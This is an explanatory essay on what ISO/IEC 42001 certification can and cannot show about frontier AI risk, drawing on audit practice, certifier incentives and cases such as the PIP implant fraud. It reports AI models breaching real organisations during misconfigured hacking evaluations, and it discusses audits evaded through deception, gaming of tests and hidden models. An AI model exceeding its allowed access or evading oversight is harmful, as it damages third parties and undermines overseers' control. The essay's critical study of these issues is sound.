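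The certifier's audit has two stages, each usually lasting several days. In the first, the auditors read the developer's policies and its method for assessing risk, talk to the people in charge, and point out problems to fix. In the second, they check whether the developer follows its policies and method in practice. For example, if a policy requires two engineers to approve every test of a model's hacking ability, the auditors would ask for the records of some recent tests and look for two names on each.

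Auditors can't look at everything. If the developer ran 200 such tests in a year and set up three of them wrongly, an auditor who picked ten at random would have about a 14% chance of picking at least one of the three. Even then, she might miss the mistake if she checked only for the two names.

The auditors present any nonconformities at a closing meeting. A formal report and a certification decision follow, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. How much the developer must fix before certification depends on how serious the problem is. In its guidance on ISO 27001, a similar standard for information security, the Cloud Security Alliance says that a company with a major nonconformity must show that it has both corrected and remediated the problem before it gets a certificate. For a minor one, a plan and evidence of correction are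 enough, and the auditor checks the remediation at the next annual visit. For instance, if some tests lacked a second name, the correction might be to have a second engineer review them, and the remediation might be new software that blocks tests without two approvals.

The certificate lasts three years. Schellman says auditors return in the second and third years for surveillance audits, which focus on how the system works in practice and cover only a sample of the controls in Annex A. A full audit follows in the fourth year. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit. If the auditor had time for only three of the 200 tests during a surveillance audit, her chance of picking a faulty one would be under 5%.

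### Who checks the certifier

A developer chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier may lose customers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), deals with this and other problems by adding rules on AI to an older standard for all certifiers of management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces many rules from both standards in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

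A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on their management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. For example, an auditor could tell a developer that it keeps no record of which tests had internet access, but she couldn't design that record, because she would be auditing her own work a year later.

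Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the audit team as a whole must understand the technical areas in the client's scope. ISO/IEC 42006's examples of technical areas are fields of AI, such as image recognition, and uses, such as fraud detection and healthcare. A certifier could also count testing whether a model can help with biological weapons as a technical area and bring in a virologist, but the examples don't suggest doing so. The team must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

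Auditors also need enough time. The final draft from ISO (2025) based audit time on the number of people involved in the life cycle of the client's AI, with adjustments for other factors. Before those adjustments, a developer with 50 people working on a dangerous model might therefore get a shorter audit than one with 5,000 people working on a low-risk chatbot.

The certifier also needs insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. NABCB's checklist includes ISO's note that this is not product liability cover, so it doesn't insure the public against what a certified company's model does.

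Accreditation means someone checks whether the certifier follows these rules. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, MHM Advisory. Jose Costa of MHM warned about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody has independently checked those firms' competence or impartiality. He competes with them, but the warning is reasonable. Their certificates might be good, but a customer can't easily tell.

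Sartoretto also reports from the Canadian accreditors' pilot that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general", and that in higher-risk settings a certifier should combine it with a specialised scheme that has testable criteria and sampling rules. Frontier AI development is surely a higher-risk setting. The INCITS project might eventually supply such criteria, but until then an accredited auditor has to rely mostly on the developer's own criteria.

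Anthropic's first audit took place before ISO/IEC 42006 was final, but ANAB, the American accreditation board, had already accredited its certifier, Schellman. ANAB now includes ISO/IEC 42006 in its requirements for certifiers, so later audits of Anthropic should follow stricter or at least clearer rules than the first.

### What the certificates cover

A published scope can be quite specific. For example, ServiceNow, a business-software company, limits its certificate to the management system behind its own AI products, including agents and tools that use other companies' models. It also gives its role, as both producer and provider of AI, and the version and date of its Statement of Applicability, so a customer who wants to know which controls ServiceNow left out can ask for that document.

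Developers of general-purpose models are less consistent. The table uses Anthropic's (2025) January announcement, Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, and Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*.

| Company | Scope as worded | Training, internal use and capability tests | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "our AI management system" | Not specified | The announcement says the certificate is on Anthropic's Trust Center, and doesn't mention the audit report |
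| IBM | The AI management system "of IBM Granite", applied to its language models | Probably covers training; the other two not specified | The announcement summarises the result of the audit |
| Microsoft | "Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat" | Names only products | Certificate and audit report on its Service Trust Portal |

IBM's scope is the only one in the table that names models. Gauthier and Leist describe the audit as covering data practices and technical safeguards, so it presumably included how IBM trains Granite. They mention no test for dangerous capabilities, and IBM could conform to the standard without such a test if its risk assessment found no need for it.

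The scope of Microsoft's certification is clear, and customers can read the report behind it. The firm Mastermind issued the Copilot certificate, according to Microsoft (2025). Copilot uses large language models, but a certificate for managing Copilot doesn't show how anyone trained or tested those models. Microsoft similarly tells customers that they can cite the Copilot certificate but have to get their own controls assessed. Microsoft's certifications for Azure AI Foundry Models and Microsoft Security Copilot also cover products and services.

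"Our AI management system" could refer to the whole of Anthropic, from the first training run to the chatbot, or only to the systems behind a few products. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the standard but shows neither a scope nor an expiry date. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and tells readers to request copies of its compliance documents through its Trust Portal.

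It is unclear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, lists the products that its information-security and privacy certificates cover, but its table doesn't include ISO/IEC 42001. The table also omits ISO 27017 and 27018, which OpenAI's *Trust Portal* says its products have, so the absence of ISO/IEC 42001 proves little. The portal's description doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001 either. On 10 June, an outside tracker, StackPosture's *OpenAI* (2026), recorded the certification as confirmed from OpenAI's portal. The tracker removed an incorrect link from the same entry that day, so it isn't reliable enough on its own.

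Either way, OpenAI's published scopes have the same limit as Microsoft's. They list products such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, but the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wasn't a product yet.

### What the companies say a certificate proves

A certificate shows that an outside firm looked at a sample of the work in scope and concluded that the management system met the standard. ISO treats certifying a management system separately from certifying a product. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) says that a management-system certificate can form part of a scheme for certifying AI products, but that other standards apply to such a scheme and to any mark on the product.

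IBM's announcement blurs this distinction. In it, David Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, says Granite is the first open model family "to meet that bar", but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a bar for models. Gauthier and Leist also say the certificate gives organisations a trusted foundation for using Granite in high-stakes settings such as healthcare. A hospital couldn't learn from the certificate how often Granite gets a drug dose wrong.

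IBM is more precise elsewhere in the announcement, where it describes its stress tests of Granite as going "beyond certification requirements". It also reports that the audit found no nonconformities and that the process took less than three months. This is good evidence that IBM had prepared well and kept its records in order, but much weaker evidence about faults outside the auditors' sample or risks that IBM had not thought to record.

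Anthropic says its certificate is independent validation that it has a "comprehensive framework" for identifying, assessing and mitigating potential risks. The auditors could confirm that a framework exists and that people use it, but not that it is comprehensive, because the company chooses the scope and the risk criteria. Anthropic also mentions rigorous testing to verify that its systems behave as intended. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on testing, but the developer decides how rigorous the tests are.

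Readers are more likely to be confused about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2025) lists certification among nine ways it may assess and mitigate risks, including catastrophic ones, and says certifications validate its "risk frameworks". In the same document, it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its framework for managing catastrophic risk. A reader could easily conclude that Schellman had approved the policy. If the policy was in scope, the auditors could have checked whether Anthropic ran the tests it had promised. They would not have decided whether the policy's capability thresholds were low enough, because the standard contains nothing to compare them with.

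Microsoft's wording is closer to what an audit can establish. Microsoft says an independent party validated how it applied the framework and capabilities needed to manage risks and opportunities, and it names the two products concerned.

These certificates still have some value. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001* argues that many AI failures come from weak organisation, such as unclear responsibility or a lack of monitoring. An audit is quite a good way to find out whether anybody is responsible for a test and whether anybody looks at the results. A badly configured test is partly an organisational failure, so Anthropic's 2026 incidents are a fair case for judging how useful its certificate was.

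### The breaches at three organisations

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the evaluations were misconfigured and dated back to April. One of the models was for internal use.

Anthropic's certificate was probably in force. The company announced it in January 2025, so a normal three-year term would run until about the start of 2028. The Cloud Security Alliance's register has an entry created or renewed in October 2025, and an undated Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials the company maintains. A dated certificate status from Schellman would be stronger evidence.

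It is much less certain whether the certificate covered the evaluations. Anthropic wrote in its announcement about designing, developing and deploying AI systems, which suggests a broad scope that could include capability tests. The help page focuses on commercial products, which suggests a narrower scope, but it is for business customers and might mention only what they care about.

The certificate made the three organisations no safer, whether or not the evaluations were in scope. If they were, Anthropic's certified management system covered this work and failed to prevent the breaches. Otherwise, anyone who took the certificate as evidence of careful capability testing was mistaken.

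The auditors didn't necessarily make a mistake. They may have visited before April, when the faulty evaluations didn't exist yet. They may have come later and sampled other work, as the auditor with 200 tests probably would. Or they may have examined the right procedure, found that it met every requirement, and left before somebody set up a test wrongly, which certification doesn't rule out.

It also doesn't follow that companies without certificates are just as safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the same month, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI had a certificate, so the two companies can't serve as even a rough comparison. A fair comparison would need many developers, and it would have to allow for unnoticed or unreported breaches and for how much dangerous testing each developer does. A company that never tests its models for hacking ability won't have a breach during a hacking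 test, but it may well release a more dangerous model.

### What should happen after a failure

Clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to bring a nonconformity under control and remove its cause, as the supermarket had to do with its missed fairness checks. The company also has to check whether the same problem has occurred or could occur elsewhere, and whether its fix worked. If one test environment wrongly had internet access, the developer would have to check its other test environments too.

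Part of Anthropic's published response fits this well. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error) for several weeks. This went beyond the minimum, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specifically require a halt. Clause 10 doesn't require public disclosure either, so a company could correct a failure like this and show its auditor the records without ever telling the public, unless a law or its own incident plan required it to.

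It is harder to judge whether Anthropic removed the cause. Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. If that incident happened after the fixes, they were inadequate, but if it was an older one that Anthropic found by searching its records for similar cases, it suggests the company was following clause 10.

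The next auditors would have to trace the failure through the management system, and where they looked would depend on who ran the tests. In 2025, Anthropic said that internal evaluations ran on its own infrastructure, while outside evaluators connected to its models remotely. For an internal test, the auditors might start by asking who approved the set-up and who was watching the logs. If an outside firm had set up the test, they would look at what Anthropic required of the firm and whether Anthropic had checked that the firm complied. They could do none of this if the evaluations were out of scope, though they could ask Anthropic to justify leaving them out.

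The certifier can act before the next annual visit. ISO/IEC 42006 has sections on special audits and on suspending, withdrawing or narrowing a certificate. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* says that Schellman suspends clients that don't comply with the conditions of certification, that a certificate is invalid during a suspension, and that its online directory shows each client's status. The policy also says that Schellman keeps complaints about clients private unless a court requires otherwise. The public could therefore find out if Schellman had suspended Anthropic, but the directory wouldn't show whether Schellman had investigated the breaches and been satisfied or had never asked about them.

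Anthropic could clear up much of this without revealing anything sensitive about its tests. It could publish its certificate's scope as plainly as ServiceNow does, state whether that scope includes capability tests and internal models, and report whether an auditor has examined the breaches since July.

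## Can certification give assurance against a catastrophe?

Anthropic could help the three organisations repair any damage its models did and then fix its tests, but nobody can undo a pandemic. A certificate might therefore be a good sign that a company deals well with ordinary failures and still offer very little assurance against a catastrophe.

There are four main reasons to doubt that certification can give assurance against a catastrophe. A company can follow its own procedures perfectly and still accept far too much risk. Catastrophes are so rare that a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Auditors come about once a year, while AI models change within months. And the company chooses and pays the auditor, and decides which parts of the business the auditor sees. There are responses to all four objections, some of them good.

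### Does a good process lead to good results?

The dam company could perfectly document a decision not to build its spillway, and the town would be in as much danger as before.

The usual answer is that good processes tend to produce good results, even when a standard doesn't require any particular result. If a caretaker has to sign a form each time she inspects a ladder, she will probably inspect more ladders. ISO/IEC 42001 is about three years old, so the best evidence on this comes from certificates for older standards.

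The most encouraging study covers OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data. BSI, which sells certification, says the study included roughly 300 certified workplaces. The researchers matched these with similar uncertified workplaces and compared the changes in their injuries. For example, if injuries fell from 10 to 7 a year at a certified factory and from 10 to 9 at its match, they would attribute two of the three fewer injuries to certification. They estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%. The workplaces that sought certification also had fewer injuries to begin with, so a buyer who prefers certified suppliers gets safer ones for both reasons.

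ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, seems to have had a smaller effect on safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business, and their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not fall.

The evidence from Spain is less favorable to certification. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

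| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and there the certified firms did nearly thirteen times worse. The survey can't show that certification caused the deaths, because certification was more common in dangerous industries and a single survey can't show what changed after a firm got its certificate. The American study is better evidence about cause and effect. Still, a certificate would have been a poor guide for a customer choosing a Spanish firm in the hope of avoiding deaths.

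One explanation for the mixed results is that some companies adopt a standard mainly on paper. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review earlier research in which firms sought certificates to improve their image or satisfy outsiders, but changed little about how they worked. This seems to matter a lot for ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Certified sites overall did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones, but the sites that implemented the standard thoroughly did. An outsider who saw only the certificates couldn't have told the thorough sites from the others.

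ISO 27001, the information-security standard, is relevant to whether a developer can protect its model's weights from theft. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 certification announcements and reports that share prices reacted positively. Share prices reflect investors' views of the companies and don't measure how many attacks succeeded.

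So certification probably makes ordinary work somewhat safer, at least where companies take it seriously. But catastrophes often have different causes from ordinary accidents. A chemical plant could halve its sprained ankles by repainting its steps and be just as likely to explode. Even if certification did reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 20%, that might be far too little. In the earlier example of a biological attack, the developer's safeguards left an added risk thirty times the limit, and a 20% cut would still leave it at twenty-four times the limit.

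### How long a clean record has to be

Five years of running models without a catastrophe is little evidence that a developer can meet a strict safety limit, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year for each AI system. That is the same as the American limit for damage to a reactor's core.

If the true risk of a catastrophe is exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of having none is about 90% over 1,000 years, 37% over 10,000 years and 5% over 30,000 years. An observer would therefore need about 30,000 catastrophe-free system-years (a system-year is one system running for one year) to say with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit.

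After *n* years without an event, the highest yearly rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The three comes from solving e^(−rate × *n*) = 0.05, which gives rate × *n* ≈ 3. The rule is too rough for a five-year record, but an exact calculation shows that five years without an event rule out only a yearly risk above about 45%.

Even if the industry pooled the records of 100 similar systems, it would need 300 years without a catastrophe, and by then the systems in use would have almost nothing in common with the first ones. More frequent audits wouldn't help, because the auditor would only be looking at the same few years more closely.

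Aircraft manufacturers have this problem too. To show from experience alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight hours, they would need 3 billion hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. Engineers instead test the parts and work out which of them would have to fail at the same time to cause the failure.

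A developer could try testing each of its safeguards separately. Suppose one serious attacker a year tries to use a model for a biological attack, and can succeed only if four independent safeguards all fail. If each safeguard fails at most one time in ten, the attacker has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, about 30 tests without a failure would show that a safeguard fails less than one time in ten. The developer would therefore need roughly 120 tests for all four safeguards, instead of 30,000 years without a successful attack.

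This is the best answer to the problem of rare events, but the multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that the attacker steals the model's weights and so avoids all four safeguards. The total risk is then about 1%, a hundred times the limit, and the 120 tests would not detect the added risk. Aircraft engineers can look for a wire or fuel line that two systems share because they know how the parts connect, but AI developers know much less about how their models work.

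Near misses can also help, because they are far more common than disasters. If developers reported every case like the Hugging Face breach, outsiders might see within a year or two whether such breaches were becoming rarer. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require developers to publish such reports.

### Models change faster than audits

If auditors visit a developer every January and it releases new models in March, July and November, the public will have used all three before the auditors return. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them.

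A certifier could reply that it audits the organisation, which changes more slowly than its models. If the developer has a rule that every model must pass through a capability test before release, the auditors can check in January whether it followed the rule for last year's three models. The rule can protect people from the next model even if the auditors haven't seen that model.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Brundage and colleagues also think that a check once or twice a year is enough for things like governance, safety culture and the rules for approving a release. But they want auditors to look again at every major event, such as a training run, a release or a serious incident, and software to monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously. The rules themselves can also change quickly. A developer could drop its rule about capability tests in February, and the auditors might not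 find out for eleven months.

One solution is a certificate that lapses. It would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the certifier would downgrade it if one of them changed materially. In aviation, according to Brundage and colleagues, an organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements has to apply to amend its approval. For AI, however, nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. The certificate might lapse every week if every small update counted, but if only a new model counted, a company could keep the old name and replace the model bit by bit.

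### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors who depend on their clients comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with 473 factories and the state's pollution regulator.

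Under the existing system, the factories chose and paid their auditors, as AI developers do. In a shorter summary of the experiment, Duflo and colleagues say that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. Independent engineers took their own readings and found that 59% did.

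Gujarat already had rules that should have prevented this. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and get recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers relies on broadly similar rules about competence and conduct, so the Gujarat results are a reason not to expect too much from it.

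For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they were more truthful about the factories that didn't pay them directly. The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, and Gujarat officially adopted the reform in 2015.

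Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other places or industries. Pollution is unusually easy to recheck, because a second engineer can take a reading at the same chimney. A second evaluator could repeat a test of a model's hacking ability in much the same way, but no instrument measures whether a company's process for managing risk is adequate.

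A certifier with thousands of clients plausibly values its reputation more than any single client, but there are only a few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors in other fields treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than about 10% or 15% of their fees, and that a specialist in frontier AI might struggle to stay under this limit. They call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. One option is a central pool like Gujarat's, though it wouldn't help much if the developer could still exclude its research laboratory from the audit.

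### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland never tested

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. It filled some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel while a respected certifier audited its quality system every year.

The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that acted as PIP's notified body, the organisation that checks whether a company's medical devices meet European rules. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that a notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, such as breast implants, also examines the design. TÜV could therefore confirm that PIP had a sound plan for making implants with the right gel, but it didn't check what was inside them. In *PIP breast implants*,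 its own account of the case, TÜV Rheinland says that it "never tested the implants" and that European law required only certification of the quality system.

PIP's employees removed the evidence of the cheap gel before each annual inspection, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. About 300,000 women received the implants, and roughly a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed had ruptured. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that health officials in several countries didn't think the implants were toxic or caused breast cancer. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, sent its own auditors to the company for three days in November 2003, according to the title page of its *Quality System Audit Report*, but PIP stayed in business until 2010, when investigators discovered the fraud. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received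 a four-year prison sentence.

TÜV said that it couldn't have discovered the fraud. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeal court disagreed in 2021, because TÜV should have noticed the "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. To illustrate with invented figures, if each implant needs 300 grams of gel, then 10,000 implants need 3 tonnes, and a company that made that many but bought only 1 tonne would have to account for the other 2. An auditor could do this sum without cutting open an implant. PIP couldn't have defeated the check by hiding the drums of industrial silicone, though it might have forged some invoices.

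The courts took years to settle whether TÜV had a duty to do such checks. In November 2013, a commercial court ordered it to compensate patients and distributors, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An appeal court cleared it two years later, saying it had met its obligations as a certifier, according to Reuters' *Appeal court clears inspectors in French breast implants case* (2015). TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* stresses that the European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. They could rely on the manufacturer's own data, according to DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017). But Jones Day explains that a notified body should make all three checks if there is evidence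 that a device might not comply. France's highest court ruled against TÜV in 2018, and the 2021 judgment ordered it to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case that covered more than 13,000 women.

The criminal courts had also found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud, but a certifier can be deceived and still have missed an easy way to catch the fraud.

Under the European Union's stricter 2017 regulation on medical devices, a notified body has to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of what they make. For the riskiest devices, it also has to compare the amount of material a manufacturer bought with the number of finished products, where appropriate. Dishonest manufacturers can no longer prepare for every visit, and the checks add little burden for honest ones.

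Auditors could track an AI developer's computing power in the same way. Brundage and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which auditors compare the computing power a company has used with the training runs it has disclosed to them. A large gap might mean the company has a model they haven't seen. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this comparison. There is no evidence that frontier developers are hiding models as PIP hid its silicone, and Anthropic disclosed its own breaches. But an auditor who relied mainly on a company's documents would have trouble telling an honest developer from a dishonest one.

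### Why airline passengers don't rely on a management system

Auditing a management system can still be valuable for safety, as long as other protections exist alongside it. American airlines must run safety management systems, which apply much the same steps as the ISO process to hazards such as tired pilots or a confusing runway sign.

Passengers have several other protections if this system fails. The FAA approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and inspects airlines, which it can also ground. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a NASA programme, so that others can learn from near misses.

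These protections cover much of what certification would miss. A manufacturer can't get design approval for an aircraft with a weak wing just by keeping good records. Near-miss reports provide information about possible crashes before they happen, and an American airline that dislikes the FAA's inspectors can't hire more lenient ones.

Independent checks can still fail, especially when they are less independent than they look. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing could not decide by itself when it would fly again. The grounding protected later passengers, but acting after an accident would be a poor model for a danger that could kill millions of people the first time. Frontier AI would therefore need to rely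 more heavily on checks made before any accident.

### What could be added for frontier AI

A safety case, like those British nuclear operators submit to their regulator, would be the most direct remedy for a process that only looks good on paper. A developer might argue that its model won't help a novice make a pathogen because the model doesn't know enough, because its safeguards block dangerous requests, or because only approved laboratories can use it. The developer would need to support the first reason with test results, the second with attempts to break the safeguards, and the third with access records. An auditor could then challenge the argument, perhaps by asking what would happen if someone at an approved laboratory lost their password.

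An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether the company has assessed its risks, while a safety case requires the company to explain why those risks are low. This helps with rare events, because the company has to give reasons for expecting safety instead of pointing to a lack of past accidents. But a safety case goes out of date when the model changes, unless someone revises it, and it doesn't change who pays the auditor.

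Outside capability testers examine the model itself, so they may find a danger that the developer's own process missed. They can also test each new model before its release instead of waiting for an annual visit. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors may need versions of a model without its safeguards, to find out how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. They also want the tests to run where the developer can't watch, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. Outside tests don't solve the problem of rare events, because they measure what a model can do and not how often somebody will cause a disaster with it. A tester who needs the developer's permission to test the next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one.

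Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each describing how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels combine safety cases, outside testing and a review of the whole company. The paper has nearly fifty co-authors. Some work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they know the subject well but would get more work if companies adopted the proposal. The co-authors call their cost estimates very uncertain.

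| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What it could still miss | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | Already possible |
| 2. Moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
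| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that are completely new | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed that someone would soon invest heavily in the methods. The costs are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so money is probably not the main obstacle for the largest developers. Giving auditors access is harder, because at level 3 they could examine any system or decision and see the company's internal messages about safety.

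An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't fully match any level on this scale. The auditors interview staff and read records from several parts of the company, as they would at level 2, but over days instead of months. They also don't have to test a model, which even level 1 requires.

The higher levels address more of certification's weaknesses. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public is using. They could catch a developer that had reported only its best results. At level 3, constant monitoring replaces the annual visit, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and somebody other than the developer pays. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count this against it.

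PIP could probably have passed an audit at level 1, where auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. It might also have passed at level 2, because auditors there still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Auditors expect to detect most concealment only at level 3, partly through compute accounting, which is the AI equivalent of weighing the gel.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These targets are realistic, and much better than a certificate alone. For the next few years, though, audits at these levels would mostly catch mistakes and carelessness. They would be least reliable when admitting a problem would delay a very profitable model, because that is when a developer has the strongest reason to conceal it. Illinois could require a higher level when its annual audits begin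 in 2028, if the methods are ready by then.

An audit at any level cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. A level 4 auditor might establish with near certainty that a developer had correctly estimated a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year and had accepted that risk. The auditor's report would be accurate, and the developer could still continue its work.
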